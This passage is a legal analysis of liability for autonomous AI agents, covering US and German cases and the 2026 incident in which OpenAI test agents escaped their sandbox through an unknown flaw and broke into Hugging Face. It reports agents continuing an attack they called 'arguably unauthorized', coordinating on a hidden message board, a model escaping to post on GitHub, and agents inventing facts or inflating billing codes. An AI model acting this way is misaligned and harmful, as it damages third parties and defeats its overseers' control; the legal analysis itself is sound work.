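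The FTC is investigating the developers OpenAI and Anthropic, along with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for safety. It opened the investigation in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), and an official confirmed it on 30 September (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

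The request for marketing materials suggests one possible theory, that the companies promised consumers more safety than they delivered. A deception claim would not require proof that anyone intended an agent to escape from a test. It would cover the platform that an agent broke into only if the company's promises had misled the platform too. The FTC might instead call the weak safeguards unfair, but it would then have to prove the substantial injury that Ferguson found missing in Rytr. The FTC has announced no findings so far.

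### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, deals directly with the excuse that an agent acted on its own. It applies when a plaintiff sues a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI and claims that the AI caused harm. The defendant may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the statute leaves other defences in place, including evidence about:

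- causation, such as proof that the harm would have happened anyway;
- foreseeability, such as proof that no reasonable company would have expected it; and
- comparative fault, meaning that someone else deserves part or all of the blame.

If the timber supplier sued in California, the workshop's owner could not argue in his defense that the software made up the quote autonomously. He could still argue that he had no reason to expect invented quotes, that the software company should have required approval for emails, or that the supplier should have checked with the rival.

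AB 316 bars a defendant from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but allows the defendant to argue that nobody could have expected the agent to act as it did. These arguments are close, and the same evidence may support both, so courts will have to work out the difference. The statute also creates no new claim, so the supplier must still prove every element of negligence, fraud or some other wrong.

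Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's narrower rule, SB 5, has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### Mobley v. Workday

Unlike the Texas AI act, US employment law has long allowed discrimination claims based on disparate impact alone. Applicants must show that a particular hiring practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and the employer can then try to justify the practice.

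Derek Mobley has brought such a claim against Workday, whose software screens job applications. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out his allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them, and that he received one rejection within an hour of applying at 12:55 a.m.

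Workday replied that it was only a software vendor, and that discrimination law covers employers. But the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. On 12 July 2024 Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent of its customers, because they had delegated to it their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage", as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. The legal agent in this theory is Workday, the company, so the objection that software cannot be an agent does not apply.

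A hypothetical that Lin had earlier put to the parties shows the theory's purpose. She asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly supplied a tool that rejected every graduate of historically Black colleges, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. An employer that used the tool without knowing this would have no intent to discriminate, and the vendor would not be the one hiring.

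Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed on the same facts, because those claims depend on a tool's effects and don't require proof of intent.

On 16 May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on age discrimination (Akin Gump, *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, 2025). Other applicants over 40 could then join the case. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

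On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes that could include millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those who joined, and that each employer chose which features to switch on and whom to reject. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little, because most applicants to any employer are rejected or hear nothing. Rejection rates by age would be more informative, but the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages.

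Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided that Workday was in fact an employer's agent or that its tools discriminated.

### Google's AI summaries in Munich

A German court went further and treated the words of Google's AI system as Google's own. AI Overviews are summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. For some searches that included the word "scam", they described a publishing house and its subsidiary as "known for dubious business practices", according to TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. The publishers sued in Munich's Regional Court I, which on 28 May 2026 prohibited Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

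European law protects search engines and hosting companies from some liability for what other people write. The headnotes to the official judgment, LG München I (2026), state that Google could not rely on that protection for its AI Overviews because they were its own content. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the court reasoned that the overviews use their own wording, that they contained claims found in none of the sources, and that treating them as search results would leave victims with no remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers themselves. Google maintains that the overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web.

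The publishers did not have to show that Google meant to harm them or had been careless, because German law allows an injunction against unlawful false statements without proof of fault. Damages would normally require at least negligence. The judgment is a preliminary ruling by a court of first instance, and other German courts need not follow it.

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) welcomes the ruling and argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he says, companies would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with software to avoid responsibility for mistakes. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, assuming an error rate of about 10 per cent and 5 trillion searches a year. The real figure must be lower because not every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of that number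 would be far too many for people to check by hand.

The Munich reasoning is easiest to apply when one company builds the system, runs it and publishes the result, as Google did. The workshop's false email came from a lab's model, through a software company's product, under the workshop's name. A court could treat the email as the workshop's own statement, much as the Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website. The Munich judgment is less useful for deciding the liability of the lab and the software company.

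### Cause, foreseeability and someone to sue

When a rule doesn't require intent, its other elements matter more. A claimant seeking compensation usually has to show that something the defendant did caused the loss. The timber supplier would have to show that it cut its price because of the email and, if it sued the software company, that requiring approval would probably have stopped the email. Mobley's case shows that this can be difficult even when the defendant is known and the product is well documented, because the claimant may not know which features were running.

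Negligence also requires a foreseeable risk. US courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the supplier need not prove that anyone expected this particular quote. A company's own tests can provide evidence of foreseeability, which gives companies an incentive not to test. Ayres and Balkin's duty to test would counter that incentive by treating a failure to test as careless in itself.

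Finally, the claimant must be able to identify a defendant whom the law covers. The federal age discrimination statute applies only to employers with at least 20 workers, so the ten-person workshop would fall outside it even if its agent cut the oldest employees' hours. Air Canada, Workday and Google were easy to find because their systems ran under the companies' names or on their customers' websites. If an agent had sent the false quote from a throwaway account, the supplier could rely on AB 316 only after discovering who had built or used the agent.

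## Criminal intent when no person chose the act

A civil court can often decide a case about an AI agent without considering anyone's intent, but a criminal court usually can't. Because a conviction can bring prison and lasting disgrace, prosecutors must prove mens rea for most serious crimes, meaning a culpable state of mind in the person they charge. If the agent chose the harmful act by itself, prosecutors have to look for that state of mind in something a person did earlier.

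### The four mental states

The Model Penal Code is a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on. It sorts mens rea into four levels, which *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay) describes as a hierarchy running from purpose down to negligence.

| Mental state | What prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The person consciously aimed to do the act or cause the result |
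| Knowledge | The person knew what he was doing, or was practically certain of the result |
| Recklessness | The person knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it |
| Negligence | The person did not notice such a risk but should have |

Recklessness and criminal negligence both require a gross departure from how a sensible person would behave, so ordinary carelessness that would lose a civil case is not enough. Juries usually infer a person's state of mind from what the person did and knew.

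The person must also have the required state of mind at the time of the wrongful act, according to an analysis in Just Security. A user can meet this requirement even if the agent acts overnight, because the user's criminal act can be giving the instruction. Similarly, someone who sets a bomb on a timer and then falls asleep is guilty of murder if it kills, because he meant to kill when he set it. But a user who learns on Friday what the agent did on Monday does not become guilty of Monday's act. If he leaves the agent running after that, he may be guilty of what it does next.

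### Three versions of a hospital fraud

*Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that uses an AI agent to assign billing codes and send invoices to the federal government. The hospital tells the agent to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After some months the agent starts assigning false codes that make the government pay more. A person who did this "knowingly and willfully" would commit health care fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison. "Willfully" generally means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful.

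Suppose first that the finance director had told the agent to bill routine visits as complex ones. He wanted the government to pay false invoices and knew this was illegal, so he is guilty. It doesn't matter that the agent chose which visits to relabel.

In a second version, the director sets only the goal of higher receipts, but he has seen the agent inflate some codes in a trial run. He goes ahead because the hospital needs the money. He is reckless, which is not enough for health care fraud. If the agent had inflated codes so regularly in the trial that the director was practically certain it would happen again, a jury could find that he acted knowingly. The outcome also depends on the offence. If the agent had scheduled too few nurses for surgery and a patient had died, a director who knew of that risk and ignored it could face a manslaughter charge, because manslaughter under the Model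 Penal Code requires only recklessness.

In the third version, the one Peterson and Nolette describe, nobody foresaw the false codes. At worst, the staff were negligent in not noticing them, and negligence does not satisfy the fraud statute.

The other example involves a small trading firm whose agent learned securities law from a pre-2010 copy of the US Code. Congress had not yet expressly banned spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can accept, so the agent treats it as legal and does it widely. A human trader relying on the same copy would probably have no defence, because "knowingly" usually requires knowledge of the facts, not of the law. The firm's staff are in a better position than the trader because they didn't know the agent was placing such orders.

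### The agent as an instrument

The simplest way to establish mens rea is to treat the AI agent as the means by which a person committed the crime. An adult who sends a small child to take someone's wallet is guilty of theft, and lawyers call the child an innocent agent. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) calls an AI system the "quintessential" innocent agent because it can carry out the harmful act but cannot have a guilty mind.

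The Model Penal Code's innocent-agent rule refers to an innocent *person*, which software is not. The federal version fits better because it applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done". A court might not need either rule, since it could treat the AI agent as a tool, like a burglar's crowbar.

In every version, the defendant must have caused the act and had the state of mind that the offence requires. The finance director who ordered false codes meets both conditions. A user who persuades an agent to bypass its safeguards might also meet them. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who tells an agent to pose as an "unrestricted archivist" and copy a competitor's private research portal, bypassing any access restrictions. The prompt is strong evidence of what the user wanted. Another user asks only for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected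 material to write it. That user started the process but did not intend any copying, so the user cannot be held liable by treating the agent as an instrument.

Agents can also hire people to do parts of a job. A courier who doesn't know that a parcel contains stolen goods is innocent, like the software. One who does know is harder to classify, because accomplice law punishes people who help somebody else commit a crime, and software cannot commit one. A prosecutor would probably have to charge the courier for his own act, such as handling stolen goods, or show that a person behind the agent was guilty.

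### What a company's employees knew

A company has no mind either, but courts convict companies by attributing employees' states of mind to them. In the US, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, explains that English law is narrower and requires the offender to be a senior manager acting within his or her authority. Both countries' rules depend on a human being having a guilty mind.

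Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court let the jury combine what different employees knew, because companies "compartmentalize knowledge" (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang). Under this collective-knowledge rule, if a clerk at the hospital sees that the billing codes have changed and a nurse knows that the treatments have not, a court could treat the hospital as knowing that its invoices are false, even though neither employee knows it.

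The rule doesn't help if no employee knew any of the relevant facts, which may be the case when an agent reads the patient files, picks the codes and sends the invoices. Intent is also harder to combine across employees than knowledge. Peterson and Nolette cite a 2009 ruling against Philip Morris, in which another federal appeals court said that corporate criminal liability depends on "the wrongful intent of specific employees". The clerk and the nurse may between them know that an invoice is false, but if neither meant to cheat the government, their intentions cannot be combined into an intent to defraud.

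According to Slabe, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes that courts treat an AI system's conduct as a company's own, much as they do an employee's, if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Slabe objects that this would ignore the company's precautions, so a careful company would be as guilty as a careless one. The court would also still have to find a state of mind. Diamantis would infer one from patterns of harmful conduct, but Slabe thinks such patterns may be difficult to prove. This second objection seems particularly strong for a single disastrous act, where there may be no pattern.

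### Recklessness in the decision to deploy

Another route, which Gervais and Nay call promising, is to examine the decision to deploy the agent. A company that releases a powerful system into a high-risk setting without adequate safeguards may be reckless even if nobody foresaw the exact harm. This avoids pretending that the software had a guilty mind, because managers made the decision to release it.

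Two experiments in their article are relevant to what companies can be expected to know. In the first, an agent had to build a working server with a login system despite missing software, file-permission errors and corrupted settings that were part of the test. Across 50 trials, the agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions, much as the furniture workshop's agent invented a rival quote. Gervais and Nay argue that companies aware of such behaviour will find it harder to call the results an accident.

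But a published experiment shows only what a company could have known, and recklessness requires that somebody actually knew. The software company's own folder of complaints about invented quotes would be much better evidence. The known risk must also be fairly specific. Almost every developer knows that agents sometimes behave unpredictably, and if that were enough, nearly every deployment would be reckless.

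Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a suspicion can count as knowledge. The Model Penal Code says that a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes that it isn't. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could apply this rule to companies that deliberately avoid testing an opaque system. It would probably cover a hospital director who cancels an audit because he expects it to reveal false codes, but not one who never thought about the codes, even if that was foolish.

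Even a clearly reckless defendant can be convicted only of an offence for which recklessness is enough. The Model Penal Code's general endangerment offence is one. It doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, but it covers only danger of death or serious injury. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could create similar offences for deploying badly controlled AI systems. They warn that broad offences could discourage innovation, and they want criminal law to "remain a backstop" behind civil liability and regulation.

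### The Uber test-vehicle death

Prosecutors had a chance to examine a deployment decision after a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the car's automated braking had been off to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", according to Fortune (2019). Uber relied on the backup driver to step in.

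The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it asked another county to decide on charges. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in her letter. She recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and she returned the case to the first office, which no longer had a conflict once Uber was ruled out as a defendant.

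In 2020 prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. That felony carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The plea agreement allowed the offence to become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

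Mukherjee and Chang use the case to argue that blame can fall on the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had. They cite the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The case supports only part of that argument. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and federal investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, so she was not blameless. Mukherjee and Chang also imply that Uber avoided prosecution because software cannot form an intent, but Polk's letter does not show this.

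Still, Uber had chosen to make the car's safety depend on one person's attention, and no jury considered whether that choice was reckless. A hospital could put a clerk in a similar position by having them approve hundreds of the agent's invoices a day. If some were false, the clerk's name would be on every approval, while evidence against the people who designed the process would be harder to find.

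### Inferring intent from the system's behaviour

Some scholars would give courts more to work with by examining how the system itself behaved. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

- **Autonomy:** how far the system chose its own methods.
- **Persistence:** whether it kept pursuing the goal and worked around obstacles.
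- **Reliance:** whether its designers built it to win people's trust.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain afterwards why it acted as it did.
- **Context:** whether the setting was high-risk, such as health care, finance or services for children.

The factors have no fixed weights, and the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one. Opacity is the most surprising factor, because intent becomes easier to find when there is less to examine. Gervais and Nay justify this by arguing that a company should not benefit from deploying a system it cannot explain.

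Mukherjee and Chang's framework, Operational Agency, uses technical evidence in place of direct evidence of human fault. The goals that developers built into the system stand in for intent. Its ability to predict outcomes, along with any warnings in its logs, stands in for foresight. Its safeguards show how much care its makers took. A court would then draw a graph with a point for each person, company and AI system, and arrows for the instructions and design choices that connect them. It would give each arrow a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, according to how much it contributed to the harm. An AI system cannot be liable, so the court would follow the arrows back to people and companies.

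Both methods apply to the version of the hospital case in which nobody foresaw the false codes. Under the five factors, autonomy and persistence are strong, because the agent chose to inflate the codes to pursue the goal it had been given. Health care is also a high-risk setting. Reliance is weaker, since nobody designed the agent to win the trust of the government's payment office, and opacity depends on what records survive. A court could reasonably call the false billing intentional and hold the hospital liable for it in a civil suit. But Gervais and Nay refuse to ascribe mens rea to a system that nobody can punish, deter or shame, so this finding would not convict anyone in a fraud prosecution.

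To apply Operational Agency, suppose also that the vendor had trained the agent to put receipts ahead of legal compliance, and that the agent's log contained an unread warning that the new codes probably did not match the patient files. The arrow from the vendor to the agent would be heavy. The arrow from the hospital would be harder to weigh, because the hospital told the agent to obey the law but never checked its invoices. Mukherjee and Chang would treat the unread warning as constructive knowledge, meaning something the developer should have known. Constructive knowledge is good evidence of negligence, but health care fraud requires actual knowledge, so the hospital and the vendor would probably both escape conviction for fraud.

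A court could convict only by treating the agent's goal or prediction as a person's thought. Critics object that this assigns a mind by fiction, and Mukherjee and Chang themselves call their framework a "permeable legal fiction". Gervais and Nay defend such methods by pointing out that corporate intent is already a fiction. But that fiction normally begins with what a real employee thought or knew. Peterson and Nolette cite a federal appeals court's view that due process generally prohibits serious criminal penalties "without proof of some form of personal blameworthiness". Imprisoning the finance director because of a prediction in a log he never saw would violate that principle.

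The objection is weaker against a fine on the company, and has almost no force against using the same material as ordinary evidence. If the vendor's engineers discussed the reward for higher receipts, or a manager opened the warning, the documents help to show what those people knew. Operational Agency is most convincing as a guide to what evidence a prosecutor should request. Mukherjee and Chang concede that new and unexpected behaviour may be hard to trace to any particular design choice, and those are the cases where a prosecutor would need the most help.

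### Is there a gap in responsibility?

Stanciuc relays Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do what would be a crime for a human and leave nobody liable. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Slabe agrees that agents' conduct can be criminal in substance but beyond the law's reach. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls the problem a "troubling responsibility gap", and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps in liability especially for the developers of AI models.

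The claim is too broad. A user who orders a crime is guilty of it, and a company whose managers ignored a known danger to life may be guilty of a crime of recklessness. But no existing route to criminal liability covers a crime that requires knowledge or intent if the agent chose the method and nobody expected it. Civil liability often remains even then. Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn to civil statutes, some of which allow double or triple damages. The False Claims Act, which covers false bills to the federal government, would suit the second hospital case well because it treats reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge.

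The absence of a criminal doesn't prove that the law has a gap. If a car's brakes fail without warning and somebody dies, the driver has committed no crime, and most people would call that an accident. The hospital's case is different because the hospital would have been guilty if a person had done the same job. A human billing clerk who inflated the codes to help the hospital would commit fraud, and so would the hospital under the US rule on employees' crimes. If an agent inflates them unprompted, the hospital receives the same money from the same false invoices, but neither it nor anyone else has committed fraud. This contrast is the most persuasive form of Weil's claim, and Ayres and Balkin wanted to close the same loophole for work handed to software.

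Several proposals aim to close the gap. Peterson and Nolette suggest that legislatures could lower the required state of mind to negligence for some crimes. They could also extend the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which allows executives to be convicted of misdemeanours under the federal food and drug law without proof of intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would make users, and the people who carry out tasks for agents, strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. It would still require intent for a separate offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. Strict liability would be difficult to extend to serious crimes in the US because, as Slabe notes, the Supreme Court has largely confined it to regulatory offences with modest penalties.

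Slabe proposes a new offence modelled on a 2023 British law. Under that law, a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In Slabe's version, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company developed and deployed it. Using a system internally would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. Slabe calls this essentially a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. He prefers it to repairing the rules on corporate intent because nobody would have to find a guilty mind in the software.

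The offence would work best against a lab that runs its own agents, because the lab holds the test results and would have to produce them to defend itself. It would work less well against the hospital, which only bought its system, because Slabe's wording covers a defendant that both developed and deployed the system.

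## Computer-misuse law and the agent intrusions of 2026

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It prohibits breaking into a computer, whatever tool the intruder uses, and allows criminal prosecutions and civil suits. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's computers during a test, and Anthropic soon made a similar disclosure. Nobody at either company had told the agents to do this. Lawyers disagree about whether the CFAA covers these intrusions.

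### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one built only for internal research. It had made them less likely to refuse such work so that it could measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a narrow route for installing software. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that route to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its live systems to get them.

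Chris Painter, the president of METR, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that about 700 took part in the intrusion (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

A lawyer would care most about what OpenAI's staff knew before the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives a partial timeline. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident and later rebuilt the affected system. The hacking tests then resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. The intrusion into Hugging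 Face began within days, and OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI says the incident shows that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic found that several Claude models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration". Some test environments were connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they had no access to it.

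### Whose access, and whose permission?

The main elements of the CFAA's broadest offence are that a person intentionally accesses a computer, does so without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given, and obtains information. Software is not a person, so a court must first decide whose access it was. The leading decision on this question is Amazon v. Perplexity, a case about shopping.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Customers let the Assistant into their password-protected Amazon accounts. Amazon objected that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that Amazon's terms of service forbade this kind of access, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon told Perplexity to stop, tried to block the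 Assistant, and sued in November 2025.

The customer had given the Assistant permission, but Amazon had refused it access. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out while the case continued. Her decision was supported by Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke another company's access even though users had shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied that rule to AI agents.

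The Ninth Circuit reversed the result on 4 August. Its central finding was that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Customers had used that tool through their own computers, so they, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could turn ordinary users of AI agents into criminals. They applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

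On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, Yona (2026) reports. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned only the temporary order, and the case itself went back to the district court.

The appeals court did not decide whose permission counts or, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, whether Perplexity lacked authorisation. It moved the question of authorisation from the developer to the user. Suppose the furniture workshop's owner sends an agent into the timber supplier's ordering website, which bans bots. The supplier can close his account and could perhaps sue him for breach of contract, since the court said that Amazon remained free to regulate access through its terms of service.

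The owner is less likely to have committed a hacking offence. In Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to him, but not by using permitted information for an improper purpose (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder?*, 2026). An owner whose agent looks only at the owner's orders stays within the areas open to him, even if the supplier's terms ban bots. His position would be weaker if the supplier had expressly told him to stay out.

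Amazon argued in its petition that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software industry association backed Amazon and said the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The digital rights group EFF replied that the court got both the law and the technology right, because users operate the browser.

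Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, worries that websites could use their terms to expose people to serious liability for everyday browsing. But he also notes that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly and that site owners need a legal way to keep attackers out. He expects courts to examine how much a provider helps its users, and to treat the provider as the actor once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line".

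Unlike Perplexity's case, OpenAI's involved no customer. OpenAI built the models, ran them and set the task, so it was the developer, deployer and user. If an agent is a tool, OpenAI was using it, so the reasoning that helped Perplexity makes it easier to attribute the Hugging Face access to OpenAI. However, the Ninth Circuit limited its holding to the Assistant and Amazon's website.

### The elements applied to OpenAI

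The table sets out the elements that matter across the CFAA's main offences and civil claims. No single claim requires all of them.

| Element | What happened in July | Does OpenAI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a protected computer, which covers almost any computer on the internet | Agents entered Hugging Face's servers | Probably, if a court treats the agents as OpenAI's tools |
| Intention to access it | Staff told the agents to solve test problems, not to enter Hugging Face | Probably not |
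| Lack of authorisation | Hugging Face had not agreed to the intrusion | Yes |
| Obtaining information | Agents took test solutions and some other private data | Yes |
| Damage, meaning harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems | Agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers | Arguable |
| Loss, which includes the reasonable cost of responding | Hugging Face had to contain and investigate the intrusion | Almost certainly |

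Authorisation is the simplest element here. The Ninth Circuit has held that collecting publicly available data from a website is not access "without authorization", but the agents entered private systems. In written reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued it. Like the unread warning in the hospital agent's log, this reasoning is evidence of a person's knowledge only if someone read it at the time.

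Damage is hard to prove from copying alone, because copying a file leaves the original intact. A prosecutor would do better to rely on the agents' control of Hugging Face's servers, which arguably harmed the servers' integrity. Loss is easier to prove, since most civil claims under the act require at least $5,000 in losses, and a company investigating a break-in across its live systems would quickly spend more than that.

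The remaining question is intent. OpenAI's staff certainly intended the models to hack, but only to hack practice targets. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) separates three situations, much like the three versions of the hospital fraud. A user who tells an agent to break in is guilty. A user who gives a vague goal to an agent that he knows can hack might be guilty if the intrusion was foreseeable enough. If nobody could reasonably have anticipated the intrusion, the law firm thinks the required intent would be much harder to prove, though ignored warnings or disabled safeguards could change that assessment.

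The July intrusion falls between the last two situations. The goal was specific, but the test was of hacking ability, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. The late May sighting is the best evidence against the company, though agents reaching the internet does not show that they would attack a particular company. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another possible warning. A day before admitting its role, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. A prosecutor would want to know who had heard about that escape before the July tests resumed.

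Prosecutors could try the collective-knowledge rule from the Bank of New England case. One team had seen the agents online, and other staff decided to continue testing. Together, those facts might prove knowledge of a risk, but the CFAA requires intentional access. Wilful blindness would not help prosecutors much either, because by OpenAI's account a warning failed to reach the right people, which is closer to negligence.

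Anthropic's case looks even harder to prosecute. If staff believed the tests were offline, they could hardly have intended the models to enter anyone's live systems.

### The argument that the act already applies

Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic about existing law. They point to section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result recklessly causes damage. A company that runs a powerful hacking model with its safeguards deliberately turned off and some connection to the outside world may have ignored a known risk. Section 1030(g) could then let the victim sue.

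They rely on two older cases. In United States v. Morris (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In Bowen v. Porsche (2021), a customer claimed that a carmaker's remote software update had damaged the car, and the court found that the customer had adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires.

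The argument has a gap, because recklessness in that section applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and in both cases it was. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and the carmaker chose to send its update to the car. Neither defendant needed to intend the harm that followed. OpenAI chose to run a test, but as far as its account shows, nobody there chose to enter Hugging Face. Another part of the same section requires no particular state of mind about damage, but it also requires intentional access. To convict OpenAI, a court would have to treat a reckless decision to run the test as an intention to enter whatever computers the agents found. The rule of lenity weighs against reading a criminal statute that broadly.

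Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told the Attorney General to give priority to cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. Alston & Bird notes that the order didn't change the elements of the offence under the act.

Cohen and colleagues also advise companies that, before reducing any safeguards, they should record the risks, the containment measures and who approved the test. They think such a record can be an effective defence to a claim of recklessness. But it could also help the other side, because a memo containing the words "the agents may get out" proves that its readers knew of the risk. It therefore protects the company only if the precautions that follow look adequate.

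As of late July, no court had ruled on criminal liability under the CFAA for autonomous hacking by an AI agent, according to Alston & Bird. Hugging Face, the victim with the clearest civil claim, has been friendly towards OpenAI, at least in public. Axios quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praising OpenAI's help with the investigation. Fifteen state attorneys general took a harder line in early August, telling OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

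### LASST v. OpenAI

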